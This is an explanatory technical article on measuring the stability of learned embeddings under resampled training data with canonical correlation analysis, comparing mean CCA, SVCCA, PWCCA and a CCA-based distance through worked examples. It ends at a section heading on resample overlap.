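# Measuring the stability of learned embeddings across resampled data with canonical correlation analysis

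## Why two trained embeddings cannot be compared coordinate by coordinate

An embedding is the set of vectors, or lists of numbers, that a trained model assigns to items such as words, images or news articles. According to the *Embeddings* page of Google's machine learning course, the distance between two vectors represents how similar the two items are. Researchers use embeddings to search and group items, and as input to further statistical analysis.

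A conclusion drawn from an embedding should stay the same if the model is retrained on slightly different data, a property statisticians call stability. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, finds weighted sums of the columns of two tables that correlate as strongly as possible. Some researchers now apply it to pairs of embeddings and treat the amount of agreement as a measure of stability. They use a method like this instead of checking whether the numbers in the two embeddings match, because the numbers can differ even when both models have learned the same thing.

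### One model, trained twice

Suppose a researcher wants to turn each of 10,000 news articles into 100 numbers that reflect the article's subject. A feature learner can do this. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (Sankaran, 2021) defines a feature learner as a mapping T(x; θ) from a raw item x to a vector of fixed length. Training chooses the parameters θ to minimize some measure of error on the training data. The length of the vector, written p, is the width of the embedding, so here p = 100.

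To see how much the result depends on the particular articles in the archive, the researcher makes resamples, which are new training sets built from the original data. One common way to make a resample is to draw 10,000 articles from the archive with replacement, so some articles appear several times and others not at all. The researcher draws two resamples this way and trains one model on each. These models are called run 1 and run 2.

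To compare the two models, the researcher sets aside a comparison set of n = 2,000 further articles and passes all of them through both models. This produces two matrices, X from run 1 and Y from run 2, each with 2,000 rows and 100 columns. Row i refers to the same article in both. Sankaran uses the same design, training each model on its own resample and then applying every model to one common dataset.

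Training also depends on random choices, which are fixed by a number called a seed. The language-model experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used one seed for the starting weights and another for the order of the training data. Changing either seed alone produced most of the run-to-run variation. Across five models of 300 million parameters each, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 with only new starting weights, 0.0072 with only a new data order, and 0.0082 with both.

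Retraining a model can produce different weights even when every seed is fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 24 retrainings of an image generator with the same starting weights, data order and training noise. The final weights still differed by about 5 to 6% of their size, because several graphics processors working together do not always add numbers in the same order. Two runs on different resamples therefore differ for at least two reasons, the data and chance events in training, unless the researcher takes care to separate them.

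### Same articles, different columns

Columns in an ordinary data table keep their meaning when new rows are added, so an "age" column still holds ages in next year's survey. Sankaran (2022), in *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings*, points out that learned embeddings lack this property, because training an embedding model twice gives two sets of coordinates that need not correspond. Sankaran compares the problem to clustering, where swapping the labels "cluster 1" and "cluster 2" does not change the quality of the clustering.

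A toy version of the news example, with four articles and a width of two, shows how complete the mismatch can be.

| Article | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local football match | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| National football match | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Local election | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| National election | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

In run 1, the first coordinate separates sport from politics and the second separates local from national news. In run 2, the first coordinate separates local from national news, and the second separates sport from politics with the sign reversed. Run 2 is run 1 rotated by a quarter turn, so the distances between articles are the same in both. Yet anyone who compared the first coordinates of the two runs would find no relationship.

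Nothing in training fixes the order of a network's hidden units, because they can be reordered without changing the network's output. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for a network with one hidden layer. The network computes W₂η(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and η is a function applied to each hidden unit separately. Suppose P is a matrix that reorders the hidden units, and we replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Because η acts on each unit separately, applying it after the reordering gives the same result as applying it before, so the new output is W₂PᵀPη(W₁x). This equals the original output because PᵀP is the identity matrix. But the hidden values, which researchers often extract as the embedding, are now in a different order.

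Hidden units usually start with random weights drawn from the same distribution, and gradient-based training updates them all by the same rule, so the initialisation determines which unit learns which feature. Bürgin and colleagues note that independent runs often learn essentially the same features in a different order.

Two trained embeddings can differ by more than the order of their coordinates. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, consider the last step of an image classifier, which computes its class scores as Wh + c, where h is the embedding of the image. Replacing h with Qh and W with WQᵀ, where Q is any rotation or reflection, leaves the scores unchanged because QᵀQ is the identity. The training error depends on h only through these scores, so nothing in the output layer favors one rotated version of the embedding over another.

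The network that Li and Ni study cannot produce every rotation of its features, so some sets of coordinates are more likely than others. It passes the features through a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and rotating an all-positive vector usually makes some of its entries negative.

Embeddings can also differ in scale and location. In *LOBSTUR*, which covers networks that embed the nodes of a graph, Jeong and Donnat (2025) note that both can vary greatly between runs, so they do not expect two embeddings to be close even when the same algorithm produced them from the same dataset. Models of different designs may also produce embeddings of different widths. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) gives the example of a Persian cat that one network places at a point with 512 coordinates and another at a point with 2,048. Coordinate 700 of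 the second embedding has no counterpart in the first.

### Variance, covariance, correlation and linear maps

A column of an embedding holds one coordinate for all n items. Its variance is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Each column in the table above has mean 0 and variance 1.

Covariance measures whether two columns move together. For each item, multiply the first column's deviation from its mean by the second column's deviation from its own mean, then average the products over the items. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

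corr(a, b) = cov(a, b) / (sd(a) · sd(b))

The division puts the result between −1 and 1 and removes the effect of units. Doubling every value in a column doubles its covariance with other columns but does not change its correlations. In the toy example, the first column of run 1 is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the first column of run 2 is (1, −1, 1, −1). Their products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to 0, so the covariance and the correlation are both 0. But the first column of run 1 has a correlation of −1 with the second column of run 2.

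A linear combination of columns is a weighted sum of them, for example 0.5 times column 1 minus 2 times column 3. A linear map makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones, with the weights collected in a matrix. The map is invertible if a second linear map recovers the original coordinates. Rotations and reflections are invertible and preserve every distance. Stretching one axis to ten times its length is also invertible, but it changes which items are near each other.

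The p × p matrix Σ_X holds the covariances among the columns of X, and Σ_XY holds the covariances between the columns of X and those of Y. For weight vectors u and v, Xu has variance uᵀΣ_X u, and its covariance with Yv is uᵀΣ_XY v. A canonical correlation is the correlation between Xu and Yv when u and v are chosen to make it as large as possible. In the toy example, weights of (1, 0) for run 1 and (0, −1) for run 2 give a correlation of 1, while the column-by-column comparison gave 0.

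### How large the mismatch is in a real network

The algebra shows that coordinates can fail to correspond, and Li and Ni measured the extent of this failure in trained networks. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, with three different seeds on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. For every test image, they kept the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its output layer.

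Li and Ni measured per-dimension reliability, the share of the variance between images that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. It equals τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of the part that persists and σ² is the variance of the part that changes with the seed. To estimate it, they correlated coordinate j under one seed with coordinate j under another, across images, and averaged over all 512 coordinates and all pairs of seeds. The result was 0.003, so on average an image's position on coordinate j in one network was almost no help in linearly predicting its position on coordinate j in another.

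They then applied Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection that brings one embedding closest to another. Per-dimension reliability rose to 0.813.

Li and Ni fitted the alignment on a random half of the test images and measured reliability on the other half. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles, so the fit will match some of the noise in the images it uses. That noise does not carry over to new images, so it cannot account for the reliability of 0.813. Reliability stayed between 0.812 and 0.814 when they changed the reference seed, and between 0.807 and 0.817 when they fitted the alignment on 25 to 75% of the images. Distances between pairs of images, which need no alignment, had a reliability of 0.823. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, alignment raised per-dimension reliability from 0.005 to 0.902.

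So for this network, nearly all of the apparent disagreement came from the choice of coordinates. But Li and Ni trained all three networks on the same images, changing only the seeds, so their experiment doesn't show how much the networks would agree if each had its own resample. There is some reason to expect less agreement. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) retrained models on five tasks, changing one source of randomness at a time. Resampling the data changed test performance more than any other source within training, and new starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. A model's performance can change without much change in its embedding, and the reverse, but these results still make it unsafe to assume that the 0.813 applies to the news archive.

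### Differences that realignment leaves behind

Reordering coordinates is a special case of rotation or reflection, so the ResNet-18 result does not settle whether reordering alone would have been enough. Evidence from language models suggests that it often would not be. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five independently trained copies of the small GPT-2 model over 5 million tokens of text. For each neuron, it took the highest correlation between that neuron's activity and the activity of any neuron in another model, then subtracted the highest correlation found in a randomly scrambled version of that other model. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 5.7% of neurons at the last checkpoint examined. That threshold is demanding, but even at 0.4 the share was only about 11%, so most neurons had no close individual match. If the models share more than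 this, the rest must be spread over combinations of neurons, which a method built on weighted sums is better able to detect.

Sometimes the runs have learned different things. In *Context Staircase* (2026), a study of how token embeddings form during training, ten runs that differed only in their seed produced final embeddings with visibly different shapes. Each embedding's pattern of similarities between tokens matched one frequency component of a statistic of the training data, and the frequency varied with the seed. A rotation preserves all distances, so it could not turn one of these patterns into another. A useful measure of stability must ignore a change of coordinates but still detect differences like these.

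### From agreement to a good embedding: four premises

A stability score summarises in one number how well embeddings from different resamples agree. Sankaran explains that researchers hope the features with high scores would reappear if someone collected new data from the same population and trained again. Jeong and Donnat go further and treat agreement as evidence of quality when the researcher has no labels to check against. They create resampled copies of a graph, train one model on each of two copies, embed a third copy with both models, and use CCA to measure how well the embeddings line up. They repeat this for different training settings, screen out embeddings that use too few dimensions, and choose the settings with the best agreement.

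For the news archive, the argument is that a high score between run 1 and run 2 shows that the embedding is stable and therefore worth using. That conclusion depends on four premises.

1. The resamples vary what the researcher cares about. Redrawing articles from one archive imitates the chance that other articles might have been in it. It does not imitate a different newspaper, or next year's news.

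2. The score exceeds what chance alone would give. CCA searches over all weighted sums of 100 columns on each side, and a search that wide will find some correlation between two embeddings that have nothing to do with each other.

3. The differences that leave the score unchanged do not matter for the intended use. Jeong and Donnat describe CCA as unaffected by translation and rotation, but stretching an axis has no effect on it either, and stretching can change which articles are nearest neighbours.

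4. Agreement indicates that the models learned real structure in the data. Two models can also agree because both failed in the same way. Jeong and Donnat warn of dimensional collapse, in which an embedding uses only a few of its available dimensions: two embeddings that have each shrunk to a single line may line up very well while containing little information about the items.

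## Canonical correlations and the scores built from them

Checking the four premises requires knowing what goes into the score. CCA returns a list of correlations, and researchers use several methods to reduce that list to one number. The same pair of embeddings can score 0.25 by one method and 1 by another.

### The search for matching directions

As before, X and Y hold two runs' embeddings of the same n items, but their widths, p and q, may now differ. A weight vector u defines a direction in X, and Xu holds each item's position along it.

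CCA first finds the two directions, one in each embedding, that correlate most strongly:

ρ₁ = the maximum over u and v of uᵀΣ_XY v / ( √(uᵀΣ_X u) · √(vᵀΣ_Y v) )

This maximum is the first canonical correlation, and the columns Xu and Yv are the first pair of canonical variables. CCA then repeats the search, requiring each new Xu to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and each new Yv with the earlier Yv. Without this restriction, the search would return the first pair again. CCA stops when the narrower embedding has no directions left, which gives r = min(p, q) correlations in descending order. They all lie between 0 and 1, because reversing the sign of v turns a negative correlation into a positive one.

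### Whitening and the closed form

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) sets out the standard four-step solution to the search, which needs no trial and error.

1. Centre both embeddings by subtracting each column's mean.
2. Whiten both embeddings. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every column has variance one and no two columns correlate. The whitened version of X is XΣ_X^(−1/2), where Σ_X^(−1/2) is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. If the columns are already uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each one by its standard deviation.
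3. Compute the cross-covariance of the two whitened embeddings, M = Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2).
4. Take the singular value decomposition of M, which writes the matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation. The stretch factors, or singular values, are the canonical correlations.

This works because substituting u = Σ_X^(−1/2)a and v = Σ_Y^(−1/2)b reduces the denominator of the correlation to the length of a times the length of b, and the numerator to aᵀMb. If a and b have length one, the maximum of aᵀMb is the largest singular value of M, reached when a and b are the corresponding singular vectors. The second singular value is the second canonical correlation, and so on.

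Geometrically, CCA is Procrustes alignment applied to whitened data, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) shows. Whitening gives every direction the same variance. Li and Ni skipped this step when they aligned ResNet-18 features, so high-variance directions dominated their fit.

That equal treatment makes CCA sensitive to small disturbances when an embedding's variances are very uneven. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets multiplied by 100, along with any error in its estimate. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) gives this sensitivity as the reason for discarding small components before applying CCA. If the comparison set has fewer items than the embedding has coordinates, the covariance matrix has no inverse.

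*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports both problems in similarity estimates from small batches of items. Even with at least as many items as coordinates, the CCA-based results changed from batch to batch, and the software sometimes stopped with an error. This happened most often when the number of items was close to the number of coordinates, and the study dropped the CCA-based scores from those comparisons. Apart from numerical error, small comparison sets also inflate canonical correlations by chance.

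### Two runs worked by hand

Suppose three independent signals, s1, s2 and e, each have mean zero and variance one. In the news archive, s1 might measure how much an article is about sport and s2 how local it is, while e is noise in only one of the runs. Run A learns the embedding (3·s1, s2). Run B learns (s1 + t, s1 − t), where t = 0.6·s2 + 0.8·e. Then t has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and correlation 0.6 with s2.

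The columns of run A have variances 9 and 1 and are uncorrelated. The columns of run B both have variance 2. They are also uncorrelated, because their covariance is the variance of s1 minus the variance of t, and those variances are equal. So whitening only divides each column by its standard deviation, and M is the matrix of ordinary correlations between the columns of the two runs.

| | s1 + t | s1 − t |
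|---|---|---|
| 3·s1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| s2 | 0.424 | −0.424 |

The two rows of this matrix are perpendicular, so its singular values are the lengths of the rows. The first row has length √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1 and the second has length √(0.18 + 0.18) = 0.6. The canonical correlations are therefore 1 and 0.6.

The singular vectors give the canonical variables behind these numbers. The first canonical variable is s1 in both runs. It equals the first column divided by three in run A and half the sum of the two columns in run B. The second is s2 in run A and t, which is half the difference of the columns, in run B. So the runs share one signal perfectly and a second one partly, although no column of run A correlates with any column of run B above 0.71.

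These values describe an unlimited supply of items. With a finite comparison set, the estimates would scatter around them.

### Changes that leave the correlations alone

Canonical correlations don't change when an axis is stretched, or under any other invertible linear map, with or without a shift. Suppose we replace X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and then add a constant to each column. Centring removes the constants. Every weighted sum of the new columns, XAu, is a weighted sum of the old ones with weights Au. Because A is invertible, every weighted sum of the old columns is also a weighted sum of the new ones. CCA therefore searches the same set of candidate columns and finds the same maximum correlations.

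*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves the same thing through whitening. If two embeddings differ by an invertible matrix, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation or reflection, which cannot change the singular values of M. The paper also points out that a measure that ignores rotations and separate rescaling of the axes ignores every invertible linear map, because every invertible matrix is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation.

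In the two-run example, multiplying run A's first column by 1,000 would leave the canonical correlations at 1 and 0.6, but an article's nearest neighbours would then depend almost entirely on s1. Morcos and colleagues see this invariance as an advantage because a network usually applies an affine map to a layer's output before using it. Whether a stability score should ignore such differences depends on what the embedding is for.

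### Averaging the list

The simplest summary is the mean canonical correlation, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_r)/r, which is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 for runs A and B. The other common choice is the mean of the squared correlations, which is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, lists both as standard in work on neural networks and calls the second by its older name, Yanai's generalised coefficient of determination.

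The mean squared canonical correlation is the share of variance explained when an analyst whitens run A and predicts its columns from run B by linear regression. Here the regression explains all of s1 and 36% of s2, which averages to 68%. The plain mean doesn't have this interpretation, and it counts partial agreement more heavily because a direction with a correlation of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the total instead of 0.36.

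"CCA similarity" can also refer to a sum. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* adds up the squared correlations without dividing by r, which gives runs A and B a score of 1.36. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), a study of connectivity in language models, drops faint directions and then sums Fisher z-transformed correlations, where z(ρ) = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). The transformation sends 0.6 to 0.69, 0.99 to 2.65 and a perfect correlation to infinity, so the sum for runs A and B has no finite value. This kind of sum depends mostly on the few directions that agree almost exactly, and it grows with the number of directions. Readers therefore have to check which formula a paper used to compute its CCA score.

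The mean canonical correlation can also be 1 when one embedding is much wider than the other. The appendix to *SVCCA* (2017) describes a 50-dimensional embedding and two 200-dimensional ones that contain those 50 dimensions exactly. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one wide embedding and carry further useful information in the other. The canonical correlations with the small embedding are the same in both cases. Dividing their sum by the smaller width, as is usual, gives a score of 1, even though three quarters of each wide embedding has no counterpart in the small one.

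### SVCCA: discarding faint directions first

A plain mean of the canonical correlations weights every direction equally, however little of the embedding's variance it explains. *SVCCA*, the 2017 paper by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues that introduced CCA to the comparison of deep networks, added a preliminary step to remove the directions with the least variance. Singular vector CCA first applies a singular value decomposition to each embedding separately, which finds its uncorrelated directions and ranks them by variance. It keeps enough of the top directions to explain 99% of the variance, runs CCA on them and reports the mean correlation.

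Raghu and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one experiment they trained two networks from different starting weights, used SVCCA to rank the directions in a layer by how well the networks agreed on them, and then restricted the layer's output to the top few. Keeping only 25 directions in a layer of 512 neurons gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer, without retraining. It took far more neurons to match this accuracy when they were chosen at random or for being the most active. The useful directions were also spread over many neurons, so even 100 neurons picked to match the top 20 directions could not reproduce their accuracy.

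They also compared each layer during training with its final state. Layers near the input mostly settled first, which suggested a training method that stops updating the lower layers one after another. This method saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. None of these experiments resampled the training data, so the paper shows what the method can detect in a network but gives no direct evidence about stability under resampling.

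Later papers that use the name SVCCA do not all discard the same directions. The 2017 paper contains two rules. Its main text keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix sums singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations rather than variances. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes a third rule, which removes every component that explains less than a fixed share of the variance, usually 1%. Sankaran keeps a fixed number of directions, K, and notes that the reduction also avoids inverting a large covariance matrix.

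These rules can give very different results. For an embedding with 512 directions of equal variance, the 99% rule keeps 507 directions, while the 1% rule keeps none because each direction explains only about 0.2% of the variance.

For runs A and B, the 99% rule keeps everything, whether the analyst adds up variances or standard deviations, and the score stays at 0.8. With a cut-off of 85%, the two versions give different scores. The first direction of run A holds 90% of the variance, so the variance version drops s2 and the score rises to 1. The same direction accounts for only 75% of the summed standard deviations, so the other version keeps s2 and the score remains 0.8.

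A fixed K of one would be worse. Both columns of run B have variance 2, as does every direction between them, so the top direction is arbitrary and its correlation with s1 could be anything from 0 to 1. In real data, sampling noise would determine which direction came first. An analyst who picks a cut-off should therefore check that it does not fall between directions of nearly equal variance.

SVCCA also loses part of CCA's invariance because it discards directions. Raghu and colleagues describe the method as unaffected by affine maps, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that this holds only if the map does not change the retained directions. If run A's second column is multiplied by 100, s2 holds 99.9% of the variance. The 99% rule then discards s1, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6, while the plain mean stays at 0.8.

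### PWCCA: weighting by share of the embedding

Morcos and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a weighted mean. Their score, projection-weighted CCA or PWCCA, is Σα_iρ_i / Σα_i, where the weight of the i-th canonical correlation is

α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|

Here h_i is the i-th canonical variable of one of the embeddings, scaled to length one, and x_j is that embedding's j-th column. The inner product ⟨h_i, x_j⟩ is large when column j varies a lot along the canonical variable. A direction that accounts for much of the embedding therefore gets a large weight, and one that accounts for little gets a small weight but is not dropped.

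In run A, the first canonical variable accounts for a column of standard deviation 3 and the second for a column of standard deviation 1, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. In run B, both canonical variables contribute equally to both columns, so the weights are 1/2 each and the score is 0.8.

So PWCCA gives two scores for the same pair of embeddings, depending on which one is used to compute the weights, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. This is awkward for a stability study, where there is no reason to prefer one resample over the other. Kornblith and colleagues combined the scores from both orders, and averaging them here gives 0.85.

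The weights also depend on the choice of axes. A direction of standard deviation 1 that lies along a single coordinate has weight 1. If a rotation spreads it evenly over four coordinates, each inner product is 1/2, so the weight becomes 2. This is why Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as the only CCA score that a rotation can change.

Squaring the inner products would remove the problem, since four squares of one half add up to 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations too gives exactly the share of one embedding's variance that linear regression on the other explains. This share is (9 × 1 + 1 × 0.36)/10, or 93.6%, when run A is predicted from run B, and 68% when run B is predicted from run A. The asymmetry remains, but it now means that run B contains nearly all the variation in run A, while run A contains much less of the variation in run B.

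Definitions of PWCCA vary as well. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defines each weight as the sum of the absolute values of the canonical variable over the items, and attributes this definition to the original software. Because canonical variables in CCA all have variance one, normally distributed signals would all get the same weight under this definition, and PWCCA would equal the plain mean.

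Morcos and colleagues had two reasons for the weighting. First, when they compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off, which suggested that the directions involved were not needed for the task. Second, the 100 directions that had settled best by the middle of training stayed stable, while the 100 that had settled worst kept drifting.

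Their other reason was a simulation with 2,000 data points and 200 simulated neurons. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried signals common to both networks, and the rest carried weak noise. As the share of noisy neurons grew, the plain mean fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA changed little. Because the noise was weak by design, the simulation shows that PWCCA works when faint directions are noise, but not how often faint directions are noise.

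Other researchers have since built on several results that Morcos and colleagues got by applying the measure to real networks. They trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, some with the true labels and some with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks with true labels resembled each other more than the memorising networks did. Wider networks also ended up more alike. As width increased, the average PWCCA distance (one minus the score) fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 in trained networks, but only from 0.67 to 0.63 in untrained ones. When they compared 200 networks with different learning rates and starting weights, the networks formed five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates. The plain mean showed the same broad contrast between true and shuffled labels, but it did not show a rise in similarity among the true-label networks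 in the last two layers.

Both methods remain in use. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), for example, uses PWCCA to compare the layers of speech models with external properties.

### Jeong and Donnat's distance

Jeong and Donnat use a distance instead of an average correlation. They apply the canonical weights to both embeddings, subtract one result from the other and take the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

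distance = ‖XU − YV‖

The columns of U and V are the canonical weights, scaled so that every canonical variable has variance one. Jeong and Donnat call this scaling indispensable because the result would otherwise depend on the scale of the embeddings. Geometrically, the distance is the difference that remains between two whitened embeddings after the best rotation.

The distance turns out to be the mean correlation in another form. Take the k-th pair of canonical variables, a and b. Both have mean zero and variance one, so if covariances divide by n, the squares of each add up to n. The products of their entries add up to nρ_k. The sum of squared differences is then n + n − 2nρ_k, or 2n(1 − ρ_k). Adding this up over r pairs gives

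distance² = 2n(r − Σρ)

For runs A and B with 2,000 articles, the squared distance is 2 × 2,000 × (2 − 1.6) = 1,600, so the distance is 40. With 500 articles and the same agreement, the distance would be 20. The formula assumes centred embeddings. Without centring, any difference between the means of the canonical variables would add to the distance.

The raw distance is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Jeong and Donnat report averages between 3,149 and 61,804 for three collections of tissue data. Their text defines the distance without the square, but they refer to the squared form when describing these results. The sizes also suggest the squared form, because an unsquared distance of 61,804 would require n times r to be at least 1.9 billion, and they recommend the method for graphs of a few thousand nodes. In either form, comparing the distances for two tissues doesn't show which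 embedding is more stable unless n and r match.

In that experiment the dependence did not distort comparisons within a collection, because Jeong and Donnat varied only one setting of the training loss. When n and r are fixed, a smaller squared distance always means a higher mean correlation. But Jeong and Donnat also propose the method for choosing among models of different sizes, where the dependence can make comparisons misleading.

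Suppose one model embeds the n = 2,000 news articles with width r = 100, and its resamples have a mean canonical correlation of ρ̄ = 0.8. The squared distance is 2 × 2,000 × 100 × 0.2 = 80,000. A second model with width 50 and a mean correlation of 0.7 has a squared distance of 60,000. Picking the smallest distance would favor the second model, even though its directions agree less well. Dividing the squared distance by 2nr removes this bias toward narrower models and leaves 1 − ρ̄.

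### Strong signal, faint noise

The scores differ most clearly when an embedding is wider than it needs to be. Suppose runs C and D both have width eight. In each run, two columns hold signals with standard deviation 1 that both runs learned, and the other six hold noise with standard deviation 0.01 that is independent between the runs. The canonical correlations are 1, 1 and six zeros.

| Score | Runs A and B | Runs C and D |
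|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared correlation | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the summed singular values | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| PWCCA, weights from the first run | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| PWCCA, weights from the second run | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Jeong and Donnat's distance, squared, for n = 2,000 | 1,600 | 24,000 |

The plain mean for runs C and D is 0.25, although 99.97% of the variance in each run comes from signals they share. The distance is large because it depends on the same sum of correlations. SVCCA with the variance rule drops the noise and returns a perfect score. PWCCA gives the two signals a combined weight of 2 and the noise 0.06, so its score is 0.97 if the canonical variables lie along the original columns. Tied correlations allow other choices of canonical variables, but the score always stays between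 0.93 and 0.98.

SVCCA does much worse with the appendix's formula. Each noise direction has a singular value 0.01 times that of a signal, so the six noise directions make up 2.9% of the sum of singular values but only 0.03% of the variance. To reach 99% of the sum, the method has to keep four noise directions along with the two signals, which gives a score of 2/6. An analyst who follows the formula and one who follows the main text would report opposite conclusions about the same two runs.

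If instead the six faint columns agree perfectly between the runs and the two strong ones are independent, the mean correlation rises to 0.75, the variance version of SVCCA falls to 0 and PWCCA falls to 0.03. Articles that are close together in one run would have no tendency to be close in the other, yet a researcher who looked only at the mean would call the embedding fairly stable. So faint directions can raise or lower the plain mean.

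### When faint directions deserve a vote

The answer depends first on how people will use the embedding. If they will search for similar articles, the faint columns of runs C and D hardly matter, because they account for 0.03% of the average squared distance between articles, and a score for that purpose should nearly ignore them. A linear classifier, however, can put a weight of 100 on a column with standard deviation 0.01, so a faint direction can determine the prediction if it carries information that the strong ones lack.

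Whether low-variance directions usually carry such information is an empirical question that the two papers introducing SVCCA and PWCCA do not fully settle. Raghu and colleagues' 25 directions were the ones on which two networks agreed most, and the drifting directions in Morcos and colleagues' training experiment were the ones that had stabilized least. Both results concern correlation, and neither shows that the dispensable directions had low variance. Morcos and colleagues present the link between variance and importance as a hypothesis.

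Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained from different starting weights and found that what the networks shared lay mainly along the directions of highest variance. In a layer with 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. For a layer like this, a plain mean of the 64 correlations would mostly reflect directions that the networks do not share.

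Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They trained ten Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to translate English into German. For each of 12 sublayers in one network, they checked whether the most similar sublayer in another network was the one in the same position. They did this for representations from four points within the sublayers, using 75,804 tokens of text. With the mean correlation, plain CCA identified the right sublayer 85.3% to 94.9% of the time. SVCCA with a 99% cut-off did worse at all four points, with 75.9% to 89.5%, and also did worse with squared correlations. The faint directions that SVCCA removed must have held information that was consistent across networks and specific to a position. PWCCA, which only reduces their weight, beat the plain mean at three of the four points.

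Every score in the family did poorly on the same test with a ten-layer image classifier. The mean correlation identified the right layer 1.4% of the time, the mean squared correlation 10.6%, SVCCA 9.9% or 15.1% depending on which average was used, and PWCCA 11.1%. Guessing among nine layers would give about 11%. Kornblith and colleagues tried other SVCCA cut-offs without success. Some layers of such a network have many units relative to the number of images, so chance correlations may partly explain the results. Removing or down-weighting faint directions was not enough to make the scores identify the right layer reliably.

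*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested the link with usefulness more directly. The study deleted between 0 and 767 of the smallest principal components from the 768-dimensional representations of ten copies of the language model BERT, each trained from different starting weights. It then trained a simple classifier to recognise the sentiment of a sentence from what was left. PWCCA distances tracked the loss of accuracy most closely, ahead of Procrustes distances and far ahead of CKA, a measure that compares the item-by-item similarities in two embeddings and barely changes when small components are deleted. This is evidence against ignoring small components altogether. But 8 of the 14 deletion levels removed at least 600 components, so the result is stronger evidence about large deletions than about the last 1% of the variance that SVCCA discards.

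Given this mixed record, an analyst does better to keep the full list of correlations and report the share of the embedding's variance along each direction. Run A's list would show a correlation of 1 on a direction with 90% of the variance and 0.6 on a direction with 10%. Run C's would show two correlations of 1 on directions with nearly all of the variance and six correlations of 0 on directions with almost none. Neither list needs a cut-off, and readers can use it to judge whether the disagreement is in a part of the embedding that the intended use relies on.

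## What a resample is and what its variation stands for

The first premise is that the resamples vary what the researcher cares about. For the news archive, the ideal test would be to collect a second archive of 10,000 articles in the same way as the first, train a model on each and compare the two models. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) similarly defines the instability of a clustering algorithm as the expected distance between its results on two separate samples of the same size from one population. Most researchers have only one sample, so they make altered versions of it, and what the score measures depends on how they alter it.

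### Choosing what to draw

Drawing articles with replacement cannot introduce a topic that the archive lacks, but it is a stricter test of stability than retraining on the same articles. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) notes that an algorithm may return the same output every time it runs on the same dataset, yet return a considerably different one when the data change slightly.

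The ordinary bootstrap also treats the units it draws as independent. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 articles cover the same trial. If the researcher draws single articles, practically every copy will include some coverage of the trial, because the chance of missing all 30 is about e⁻³⁰. A second archive might include none, because the trial might never have taken place. If the researcher instead draws whole stories, each with all its articles, about 37% of copies will omit the trial.

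Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, compared drawing whole documents with drawing single sentences when resampling text for word embeddings. They did so because some words, such as a defendant's name in a court opinion, are common in one document and rare elsewhere. Drawing whole documents either keeps such a word or removes it altogether. Their six collections of text included 8,786 sports articles and 3,666 music articles that the New York Times published in 2000. Longer documents and smaller collections led to more variation between copies.

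The right unit to resample depends on the population the conclusion is about. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which trains models on long records from individuals and households, draws whole participants or households. Sankaran cut tissue images from 41 breast cancer patients into 16 patches each and treated the patches as items. Resampling patches imitates taking other patches from the same patients, which may vary less than patches from new patients would.

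### How much two resamples have in common

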